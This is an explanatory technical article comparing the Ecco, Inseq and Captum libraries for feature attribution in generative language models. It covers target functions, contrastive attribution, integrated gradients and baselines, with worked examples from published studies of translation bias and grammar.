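# Feature attribution for generative language models with Ecco, Inseq and Captum

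## What attribution toolkits compute, and how the three libraries differ

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. When a vision model labels a photograph "husky", an attribution method scores each pixel, so a person can see whether the high scores fall on the dog or on the snow behind it. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) starts from this example and applies the idea to language, scoring words instead of pixels.

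Ecco, Inseq and Captum are open-source Python libraries that compute attribution scores for generative language models. The user supplies a trained model and a prompt, and the library scores how much each part of the prompt contributed to each piece of the output. It usually draws the scores as a coloured heat map. Most of the underlying methods are older than the models. They came from computer vision and general machine learning, and researchers later adapted them to text. *Grad-ELLM* (2026), a paper on a newer method for text generators, sketches this history in its review of earlier work.

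### How a language model generates text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Alammar prompted GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, for the year of William Shakespeare's birth. The model output the correct year, 1564, as two tokens, "15" and "64", because its vocabulary has no single token for that number.

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that represents the token at the input, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions. In a text generator, it gives each position a weighted mixture of vectors from that position and the ones before it. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. It often holds two-thirds of a layer's parameters,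 and its individual units are the "neurons" that Ecco can also group by factorizing their activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

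A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text so far and runs the model again on the longer text. The code in Ecco's *Language Model* documentation does this literally: at each turn of a loop it joins the new token's number to the list of input numbers, and it stops at a length limit or at a token that marks the end of the text. Models that work this way are autoregressive, meaning that every output depends on the outputs before it. For a prompt x and an output of m tokens y₁ to yₘ, the log-probability of the whole output is therefore a sum over steps:

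log p(y₁ … yₘ | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to m.

### Why generation needs a matrix

A classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative gives one answer per review, so attribution needs only one score per input token. A generator produces a new token at every step, and each generated token needs its own set of scores. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) write these scores as a matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the importance of input token i for generated token j. The set of inputs also grows, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next step.

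The attribution matrix below is theirs, with rows and columns exchanged. The translation model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", and the scores were computed with input × gradient. Each row gives the scores for one Dutch word. The columns are the inputs, first the English words and then the Dutch words already written.

| Word explained | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De (generated) | leraar (generated) | verliest (generated) | zijn (generated) |
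|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The fourth row contains a mistake, because *zijn* means "his" and the English has "her". The English word "teacher" scores only 0.03 there, while *leraar*, the Dutch word for a male teacher, scores 0.13. Sarti and colleagues took this as a hint that the noun the model had just written influenced the wrong pronoun more than the noun in the source sentence did. That reading depends on the scores for generated words, in the right-hand columns. The highest score in the row, 0.21, belongs to "her", so a large score does not mean that the model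 used a word correctly.

M2M-100 has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a separate decoder, which writes the translation. A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 keeps prompt and output in one sequence, but its matrix has the same staircase in the right-hand columns. With n prompt tokens, there are n + t − 1 inputs to score at step t, so an output of m tokens yields nm + m(m − 1)/2 scores in total. Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* uses a prompt of 18 tokens and an output of 15, which gives 270 scores for the prompt and 105 for the influence of earlier output tokens on later ones.

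Captum returns only the 270, without scores for earlier output tokens, so a table made that way would have had no column for *leraar*. In Captum's source code, the gradient wrapper computes values for those tokens and then discards them, while the perturbation wrapper alters only the prompt. Ecco passes both the prompt and the output so far to its attribution step. Inseq includes earlier output too, but for encoder-decoder models the user has to turn on `attribute_target`, which is off by default according to Inseq's *Models* documentation.

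### Faithful and plausible scores

Researchers judge attribution scores by their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect what the model's output depends on, and their plausibility, meaning how well they match what a person would expect. A heat map for a stereotyped pronoun that highlighted "teacher" would seem plausible to anyone who has read about gender bias in translation, whether or not the model had used that word. A faithful heat map might make no sense to the same reader if the model had relied on a comma.

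Nobody can tell which kind of map they have just by looking at it. Sarti and colleagues also tested their Dutch sentence by replacing *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht*, and the probability of *haar* ("her") rose by 0.20. This behavioural evidence fits their reading of the scores, but it covers only one sentence.

Attribution scores come from three families of methods. Gradient methods compute how sharply the number being explained would change if a token's embedding moved slightly. Perturbation methods remove or replace part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Internals-based methods use quantities the model already computes, most often its attention weights. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) notes that perturbation methods can treat the model as a black box, whereas gradient methods need access to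 its weights.

Even within one family, the choice of method can change a study's result. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form "O bir …", each naming an occupation. The Turkish pronoun *o* has no gender, and the model used "she" in only 5 translations. They then tested whether the occupation word received higher scores when US labour statistics showed a workforce further from an even split of men and women. The rank correlation was significant for plain gradients (0.25) and input × gradient (0.22). For integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, it was 0.09 and not significant.

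### Captum, Ecco and Inseq

Captum, the oldest of the three, comes from Meta and works with PyTorch, the framework researchers use to build many neural networks. Its first release dates from September 2019, according to piwheels' *captum* package listing, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues described the library in a paper the following year. Miglani and colleagues say Captum was built because few open-source tools then offered a range of attribution methods in one place, especially for text. The library's general paper, *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021), stresses that methods from computer vision are implemented generically, so they run on any model that meets their technical requirements. The package page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists model developers and interpretability researchers as the main audience, and also mentions engineers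 who run models in production.

For its first four years, Captum had no special support for text generation, so users had to write their own code to split a prompt into scorable parts and step through the output. Version 0.7.0, released in December 2023, added wrappers to do this. Miglani and colleagues focused on perturbation methods and on letting the user decide what counts as one part of the prompt. Their running example is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Blanking out the token "Palm" would leave a town that does not exist, and the model's response might reveal little about how it handles the real prompt. The wrapper lets the user mark "Palm Coast" as one unit and choose "Seattle" as its baseline, the reference input that stands for the unit's absence. The user can also make the city and state change together.

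The wrappers cover five perturbation methods. Feature ablation replaces one unit at a time. Shapley values, in an exact and a sampled version, average a unit's effect over many combinations of the others. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit a simple model to the outputs for many altered prompts. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation, these last two score only the output as a whole and don't produce a matrix. For gradient methods, version 0.7.0 offered integrated gradients. Version 0.8.0 added two more, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, along with caching that saves the perturbation methods from repeating work at each step. Captum's Llama 2 tutorial still describes integrated gradients as the only gradient method for language models, which hasn't been true since 0.8.0.

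J Alammar, author of the visual guide *The Illustrated Transformer*, started Ecco alone, releasing the first package in November 2020, according to the changelog in Ecco's *Visualization tools for NLP machine learning models* (2020), and publishing the paper in August 2021. Alammar observed that work on input scores for text mostly concerned classification. Ecco was meant to let users generate text in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, then hover over any output token to see the earlier tokens darken according to their scores. Ecco's documentation addresses a general audience, offering an easy introduction to language models, as well as people closer to the field. The package also shows how each layer ranks candidate tokens and which neurons respond to which words. Alammar treats these visualizations as a source of hypotheses to test.

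Ecco has built on Captum since version 0.1.0, released on 29 December 2021. According to the release notes of Ecco (2021), that version replaced the library's own implementations with Captum's and brought the number of methods to nine. Ecco previously had its own code for input × gradient, so the 2021 paper lists PyTorch, Transformers, scikit-learn and other packages as its foundations but not Captum. Miglani and colleagues (2023) describe Ecco as built on Captum's methods. One of the nine methods, Guided GradCAM, cannot be used in Ecco because Captum's general paper restricts it to convolutional networks, and Ecco wraps transformers.

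Researchers at the universities of Groningen and Amsterdam and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence released Inseq in 2023. They built it for text generation from the start and took most of its methods from Captum. In their view, earlier tools lacked a convenient way to run the same analysis many times. Inseq can score an entire dataset in one call, save the results with a record of how they were produced, and report the model's probability or uncertainty at each step next to the scores. Sarti and colleagues consider Inseq better suited to repeated quantitative measurement and Ecco to close examination of a model's internals. The package page, Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models*, lists 19 publications from 2023 to 2025 that used the library, besides its own paper.

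Inseq 0.7.1 has seven gradient methods, attention weights, and four methods that it classes as perturbation. Miglani and colleagues described both Ecco and Inseq as mainly gradient-based, which no longer fits Inseq. Inseq can also explain quantities other than the probability of the generated token, such as the difference between that token and a named alternative.

| | Captum | Ecco | Inseq |
|---|---|---|---|
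| Models | Any PyTorch model; the language-model wrappers expect Hugging Face conventions | GPT-2 family in 2021; T5 and locally stored models since 0.1.0 | Most decoder-only and encoder-decoder models in Hugging Face Transformers |
| Methods for generated text | Five perturbation, three gradient | Nine from Captum, one of them only for convolutional networks | Seven gradient, one attention, four perturbation |
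| Unit of attribution | Any span the user defines (perturbation); tokens (gradient) | Tokens | Tokens, which the user can merge into words or longer spans |
| Scores for earlier output | No | Yes | Yes; optional for encoder-decoder models |
| Default target | Log-probability of the output | Model's score for the generated token (2021 paper) | Probability of the generated token |
| Output format | One score per unit for the whole output, plus a matrix for most methods; static plots | Shaded text that responds to the mouse, or percentages with bars | Matrix with optional step-by-step probabilities; heat map, HTML or JSON file |
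| Interface | Python | Jupyter notebook | Python, notebook, command line |
| Dependence on Captum | | Since 0.1.0, December 2021 | From the start, for most methods |
| Latest release | 0.9.0, 17 April 2026 | 0.1.2, 9 January 2022 | 0.7.1 |

Captum's perturbation wrapper explains a log-probability unless the user asks for a probability, whereas Inseq's source code sets plain probability as the default. With default settings, the same method on the same prompt will therefore give scores on different scales in the two libraries. Captum and Inseq also accept any output text the user supplies, so a user can test what in the prompt would favour a sentence the model did not write. Ecco's documented `generate` function takes a prompt and scores the text the model produces.

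Captum and Inseq both run on recent versions of Python, though Captum's makers retired its visual interface, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0. Ecco has changed little. Its last release came eleven days after the switch to Captum, and RepositoryStats (2025) counted 31 changes to the main code between January 2022 and February 2025, with 33 issues open. Ecco's package page still labels it an "alpha release" and warns against production use. Its age matters because Ecco looks up the names of a model's embedding and feed-forward layers in a configuration file and stops with an error if they are missing. Users have to supply those names for models newer than the library, and the rest of the code may still not work with them.

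LIT and Interpreto are two related tools. LIT, the Language Interpretability Tool, was introduced by Tenney and colleagues in 2020 and shows whole datasets, model predictions and explanations in one graphical interface. Sarti and colleagues found it awkward for small experiments because, in 2023, it took time to learn and required a custom wrapper for each Transformers model. Interpreto, from December 2025, is more similar to the three libraries. Its *API* documentation describes a new attribution method as having two components: a "perturbator", which produces altered versions of the input, and an "aggregator", which combines the model's responses into scores. This lets gradient and perturbation methods share one calling convention. Interpreto's *attribution walkthrough* also demonstrates a setting that controls the size of the text units that receive scores.

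## Choosing what to explain at each generated token

An attribution method explains a single number, but at each step a language model outputs one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The user or the library therefore has to choose a target function, which computes the number to explain. Two target functions can rank the same inputs differently, even when the model, prompt and output are the same.

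### The attribution loop

Inseq and Captum both start from a finished output. Inseq has the model write the whole text and then goes back to the first output token. Captum does the same when the user supplies no output, and by default lets the model write up to 25 tokens with sampling turned off. The loop for output token t then has five steps:

1. Join the prompt and the output tokens that come before t.
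2. Run the model on this text and read the logits at the last position.
3. Compute the target function for token t, such as its log-probability.
4. Apply the attribution method, which scores the inputs by their effect on that number.
5. Append token t and move on to the next one.

If the prompt is "The manager went home because" and the output is "he was sick", the first step scores the five prompt words for their effect on "he". In a library that also scores earlier output, the second step scores those five words and "he" for their effect on "was". Inseq users who only care about the pronoun can set a start and end position to skip the other steps.

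A perturbation method repeats steps 2 and 3 for every altered prompt. The output stays fixed, even if the model would have answered an altered prompt differently. An error trace in the PyTorch forum thread *Trying to explain Zephyr generative LLM* shows this in an older version of Captum. The code loops over the target tokens and computes log-probabilities from the logits at the last position.

Captum can also do this in one pass. No position receives information from later ones, so a single run over the prompt and the full output gives the predictions for every output token. For the tutorial's 18-token prompt and 15-token output, feature ablation needs 19 versions of the prompt, the original and 18 altered ones. This takes 285 model runs in token-by-token mode and 19 in one-pass mode, although with caching most of the 285 take little compute. Token-by-token mode is the default because it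 reproduces the way the model generates text. Both modes explain the same quantity, but according to Captum's documentation, one-pass mode is more efficient and may give slightly different logits, partly because of caching.

### Supplying the output text

When users supply the output, Inseq feeds the given tokens to the model one at a time, even if the model would have generated different ones. Sarti and colleagues call this constrained decoding and suggest it for uses such as comparing sentences that differ in one word.

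The risk is that the model would hardly ever write the supplied text. Sarti and colleagues refer users to *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021), which tested English-to-German translation models on errors that such models almost never make. One error was to replace a random noun with *Ding* ("thing"), as people sometimes do in casual speech. Vamvas and Sennrich paired each correct translation with a copy containing the error and counted how often a model scored the correct version higher.

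When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from human-written translations, small models trained on a larger model's output gave the correct version a higher probability in 94.7% of pairs. Taken at face value, this suggests the models would write a stray *Ding* fairly often. With pairs built from machine translations, which were closer to what the models would write, the figure rose to 98.7%. The same change raised the figure from 91.2% to 99.6% for a second rare error, a wrong genitive.

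These experiments measured probabilities, not attribution scores, but constrained attribution also forces the model to follow supplied text. A heat map for a supplied sentence shows how the model processes that sentence, but isn't evidence that the model tends to produce it. Users can check how probable the text is under the model by having Inseq print each token's probability next to the scores.

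### What each target function explains

Inseq calls its built-in target functions "step functions". The `attributed_fn` setting selects the number to explain, and `step_scores` prints additional numbers without changing the attribution.

A toy model with three tokens, "he", "she" and "the", shows how the choice of target function matters. The logits of "he" and "she" start at 0, and the logit of "the" is always 1. Input a adds 2 to the logits of "he" and "she". Input b adds 0.5 to the logit of "he" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "she". With both inputs present, "he" has a probability of 0.63. The table shows how much each target function falls when one input is removed; a negative score means it rises.

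| Target function | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "he" | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "he" | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Log-probability of "he" | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Entropy of the distribution | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Probability of "he" minus probability of "she" | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Explaining the **logit** shows which inputs raised the token's raw score, even if they raised other tokens' scores just as much. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed this out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and concluded that individual logits are meaningless on their own. Their experiments used image classifiers,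 but language models use the same softmax. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found that gradients taken before and after softmax can lead to radically different conclusions.

**Probability and log-probability.** These targets show which inputs favoured the token over the rest of the vocabulary. The gradient of the log-probability makes the comparison explicit:

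∇ log p(t) = ∇z(t) − Σ p(w) ∇z(w), with the sum running over all tokens w.

The second term is an average over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise argues that explaining an image classifier's softmax output already amounts to a weighted contrast with the other classes.

The gradient of the plain probability is the same expression multiplied by p(t), so a plain gradient method ranks the inputs identically for both targets at any one step. The choice of target matters when a user compares scores across steps. If removing a word lowers one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.30 in probability and 0.41 in log-probability. If the probability falls from 0.020 to 0.001, the score is 0.019 in probability but 3.0 in log-probability.

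**Entropy**, −Σ p(w) log p(w), measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, regardless of which token it generates. Attributing entropy to the inputs shows which of them made the prediction more or less certain. In the toy example, both inputs made it more certain, and b had the larger effect.

Inseq also offers cross-entropy, which for a single token is the negative log-probability, and the token's average probability over several runs with random parts of the network switched off. Other step functions compare the model's output with and without some context. Captum's gradient wrapper always explains log-probability. Miglani and colleagues describe support for custom functions such as entropy, but the documented options for the perturbation wrapper are only log-probability and probability.

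### Explaining a whole answer

To explain a whole answer, Captum sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Feature ablation and Shapley values are linear in the target, so an input's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the individual tokens, and positive and negative scores can cancel out.

Adding up scores across an output can hide large effects that cancel out, as in the example about Dave, the lawyer from Palm Coast. Miglani and colleagues used Shapley value sampling to score parts of the prompt for the output "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The city scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. A user who saw only the total, −0.07, would conclude that the city hardly mattered. "Lawyer" had a smaller effect on golf, at 0.76, but a larger total, at 0.59.

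The sum also applies only to one exact wording, so a paraphrase with the same meaning would get its own scores. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) investigated several alternatives. They call these "scalarizers", which are functions that turn a generated text into a number for a perturbation method to explain.

### Contrastive attribution

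Contrastive attribution explains why the model predicted one token, the target, instead of a specified alternative, the foil. It usually attributes the difference between their logits, z(target) − z(foil).

In the toy example, explaining "he" alone gives input a a score of 2 and input b a score of 0.5, so a appears four times as important. Explaining "he" rather than "she" gives a = 0 and b = 1. Input a could be a word like "because", after which a pronoun of either gender is likely, and b could be a man's name earlier in the text. For a user investigating gender bias, the first scores mostly reflect grammar.

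The logit difference equals log p(he) − log p(she), because the softmax denominator cancels out. Any function added to all logits also cancels, which removes the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret described. The example on Inseq's package page instead uses `contrast_prob_diff`, the difference between plain probabilities, where shared evidence does not fully cancel. In the toy model, input a shifts more probability from "the" to "he" than to "she", so it still scores 0.19. `contrast_logits_diff` is the better choice for removing shared evidence.

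Inseq users supply two complete texts, such as "The manager went home because he was sick" and the same sentence with "she". According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, version 0.4.0 required both texts to have the same number of tokens. Version 0.5.0 removed this requirement. It lines up texts of unequal length from the right, unless the user specifies which tokens to compare. Only the step at the pronoun compares "he" with "she". The next step compares "was" after "he" with "was" after "she".

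### Tests of contrastive explanations

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced contrastive versions of gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure (which blanks out one token at a time) for language models. In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually gave the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". Contrasting "barking" with the foil "crying" made "dog" stand out, while the foil "walking" made "stop" stand out.

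Yin and Neubig's first experiment used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find such evidence words and checked how highly each method ranked them. Their main measure, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word, so a method that always ranks an evidence word first scores 1.

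For pronouns that must match a person's gender, contrast raised the score for GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79 with gradient × input and from 0.76 to 0.96 with erasure. But across 11 grammatical patterns and three methods, the contrastive version scored higher in only 23 of 33 comparisons for GPT-2 and 18 of 33 for GPT-Neo.

All ten of GPT-2's losses came from patterns where the evidence usually stood directly before the predicted word. In "this mouse", for instance, "this" rules out "mice". On the simplest such pattern, gradient × input scored 0.98 and its contrastive version scored 0.60. When an adjective separated the two words, the ordinary score dropped to 0.35 and the contrastive version did better, at 0.48. The ordinary method's high scores may partly reflect a tendency to highlight the previous word, which would score well whenever that word is the evidence. The test measures plausibility,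 since the rules mark what a grammarian would look at, and GPT-2 may have used something else.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 answers.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
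| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

After allowing for differences between students and word pairs, contrastive explanations improved the students' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual significance threshold. Their ratings improved much more than their guesses, at least for erasure. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, the students guessed correctly about half the time, no better than chance, whichever explanation they saw.

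*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) repeated the grammar test on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models and added two datasets. Its methods, which trace each token's contribution to the logit difference through the layers, matched the grammatical evidence better than contrastive gradients and erasure did. In one example, GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have" for the subject "report". Contrastive gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure all failed to single out that word and disagreed with one another. A well-chosen target function therefore doesn't make up for an unreliable attribution method.

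More recently, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied contrast to ordinary benchmark failures in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would lead the model back towards a correct answer. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits with AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through the network. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, and its score clearly showed this in the model with 4 billion parameters but not in the smallest one.

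Tan and colleagues judged that the heat map alone revealed what had gone wrong in most of the instruction, agent and coding failures they analysed. Many mathematics failures remained unexplained even after they traced relevance through the layers. These were human judgements, and two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before discussing the categories. Stronger evidence comes from a more objective check on 60 failures, in which masking an average of 1.7 top-scoring tokens was enough to move the model off its wrong choice, compared with 3.7 for plain gradients. These results cover only failures with a usable pair of tokens, which Tan and colleagues found in 17% of the agent failures, about 20% of the instruction and coding failures, and 41% of the mathematics failures.

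### Occupations and pronouns in Turkish

Sarti and colleagues also applied constrained decoding and contrast to their 49 Turkish sentences about occupations, for which the model had chosen "she" only 5 times.

They first analysed the pronoun the model had chosen, comparing the scores of the genderless *o* and of the occupation word with the gender imbalance in each occupation's workforce. They then forced the model to write both "She is a …" and "He is a …", subtracted one set of scores from the other, and compared the differences with the percentage of women in the occupation. The table gives Kendall's rank correlations, with an asterisk where p < 0.05.

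| Measure | Chosen pronoun: *o* | Chosen pronoun: occupation | "She" vs "he": *o* | "She" vs "he": occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.16 | 0.25* | 0.23* | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Input × gradient | −0.11 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.01 |

Four of the twelve correlations were significant, none of them for integrated gradients. In the first analysis, the occupation word's score correlated significantly with workforce imbalance under two methods. In the second, the occupation word's score had no significant correlation under any method, but the score for the word *o*, which is the same in every sentence, had one under two methods.

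The pronoun's probability gave a clearer result. It had almost no correlation with workforce imbalance in the first analysis (0.01), but in the second, the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities correlated significantly with the percentage of women (−0.44). The model's preference for "he" tended to be weaker in occupations with more women. Sarti and colleagues took this as support for contrastive approaches, but the result comes from comparing probabilities, which requires no attribution. The second analysis also forced "she" in 44 sentences where the model had chosen "he". Sarti and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of Inseq, not as a definitive analysis of bias.

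### Dependence on the foil

Every contrastive score depends on the foil. Yin and Neubig studied this by explaining why GPT-2 predicted common words rather than each of 10,000 foils, then grouping foils with similar explanations. When the target was "he", the foils "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" fell into one group, so exchanging one for another would change the explanation little. Male names formed a separate group. GPT-2 relied partly on earlier mentions of a man's name when predicting "he" instead of that name.

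Tan and colleagues tried three other token pairs for each of 12 failures and found that on average 7.5 of the 10 highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. This suggests the top-scoring tokens are fairly stable across similar corrections of the same mistake, but the test was small and didn't cover foils that change the question, as "crying" and "walking" do for the barking dog.

Sampling makes the choice harder. After "His personal interests include", a model might give 50 hobbies a probability of 2% each, and sampling might then pick "golf". Comparing "golf" with "hiking" covers only one of the 49 alternatives, and nothing in the input explains why sampling picked "golf" instead of another hobby. Inseq can flag such steps by printing the entropy or `top_p_size`, the smallest number of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If `top_p_size` is large, log-probability is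 a safer target than any single contrast, although its scores will mix the input's effect on "golf" relative to other hobbies with its effect relative to all other tokens.

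## Gradient scores and their reduction to one number per token

A gradient measures how fast the target function changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Token numbers can't change this way because they are whole numbers. If "dog" is entry 5,000 in a model's vocabulary, the next entry is 5,001, which may be an unrelated word. The embedding lookup is therefore not differentiable, as Miglani and colleagues point out, so attribution libraries take gradients with respect to the embedding instead. An embedding can move slightly in any direction, although nearly all the points it could move to don't correspond to any token.

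The gradient has one value for every dimension of every embedding. GPT2-XL's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions, so a prompt of 18 tokens gets 28,800 raw scores for each generated token. The library aggregates these into the 18 scores shown in a heat map, one per prompt token. The gradient method and the aggregation method can each change which token ranks first.

### Saliency, input × gradient and integrated gradients

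In the formulas below, f is the target function, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, x′ is the baseline, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element.

- Saliency: ∂f/∂xᵢ
- Input × gradient: xᵢ ⊙ ∂f/∂xᵢ
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ⊙ ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1

Saliency measures how sensitive f is to small changes in the embedding. Input × gradient estimates how much the embedding contributes to f. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output, and input × gradient uses the gradient in place of the coefficient.

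*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients because a gradient at a single point can miss a contribution entirely. Its example is the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient at the input is 0, so saliency and input × gradient are both 0, even though f rises by 1 between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

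The gradient of a token's probability also shrinks when a language model is confident. If only two tokens are possible, the gradient of one token's probability with respect to the difference between their logits is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. This factor doesn't change the ranking of inputs, and neither does the factor that separates probability from log-probability. But flat regions deeper inside the network can change the ranking, because they can affect one input and not another.

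### Completeness and the number of steps

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the change in the target function between the baseline and the input:

Σ scores = f(x) − f(x′), summed over all tokens and all embedding dimensions.

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it gives the scores the same unit as f. If f is a log-probability, a token with a score of −0.5 accounts for a decrease of 0.5 relative to the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also treats completeness as the property that gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. Saliency and input × gradient do not guarantee completeness.

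A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it evaluates it at m evenly spaced points and averages the results. The table shows the result for the saturated function, using the rule from the 2017 paper, which places the last point at the input.

| Steps | Points on the slope | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
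| 101 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With a single step and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients equals input × gradient. Completeness also provides a convergence check. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and if their total is far from that value, more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. For a translation model they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. In their study of Turkish occupations, Sarti and colleagues chose the number of steps so that the error stayed below 0.05.

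The check only tests the arithmetic. A total can match to three decimal places even if the baseline makes no sense for text.

Each step needs one forward pass and one backward pass. For an output of 15 tokens, 300 steps per token take 4,500 of each, while saliency takes 15. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, timed on one example with a single workstation graphics card. At that speed, saliency takes about 0.1 seconds per generated token and 300 steps take about 29 seconds, unless the program processes several steps at once. Backward passes also need memory, which Inseq can reduce by loading a model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Input × gradient on GPT2-XL then fits in under 6 GB, according to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms.

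### Baselines and paths

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline in which every embedding is zero. They argued that training tends to move the embeddings of unimportant words closer to zero, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. They acknowledged that, unlike a black image for a vision model, a sequence of zero vectors is not a valid input for a text model.

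The choice of baseline changes the sum of the scores. Suppose a model gives the generated token a probability of 0.5. If the baseline input gives all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, the scores add up to 10.1 in log-probability. If it gives the generated token a probability of 0.1, they add up to 1.6. A token whose embedding equals its baseline always scores zero, however much the model relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

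The points between baseline and input are also a problem, because an embedding scaled to 40% of its length usually doesn't correspond to a word. Two methods in Inseq therefore change the path. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path through points close to real words. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, moved one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and left the rest of the sentence intact. Enguehard also proposed using the "mask" token as the baseline instead of the padding token, since masks appear throughout some models' training. GPT-style models have no mask token, so this proposal doesn't apply to them.

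Sanyal and Ren tested their method on sentiment classification. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) added question answering and reported better results than existing methods on nearly all its measures. Neither test shows how the altered paths behave when a model writes long text.

GradientSHAP uses many baselines. It repeatedly draws a baseline from a set, picks a random point between that baseline and the input, and averages the resulting scores. This is a sampled form of expected gradients, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes as integrated gradients with a distribution of baselines instead of one.

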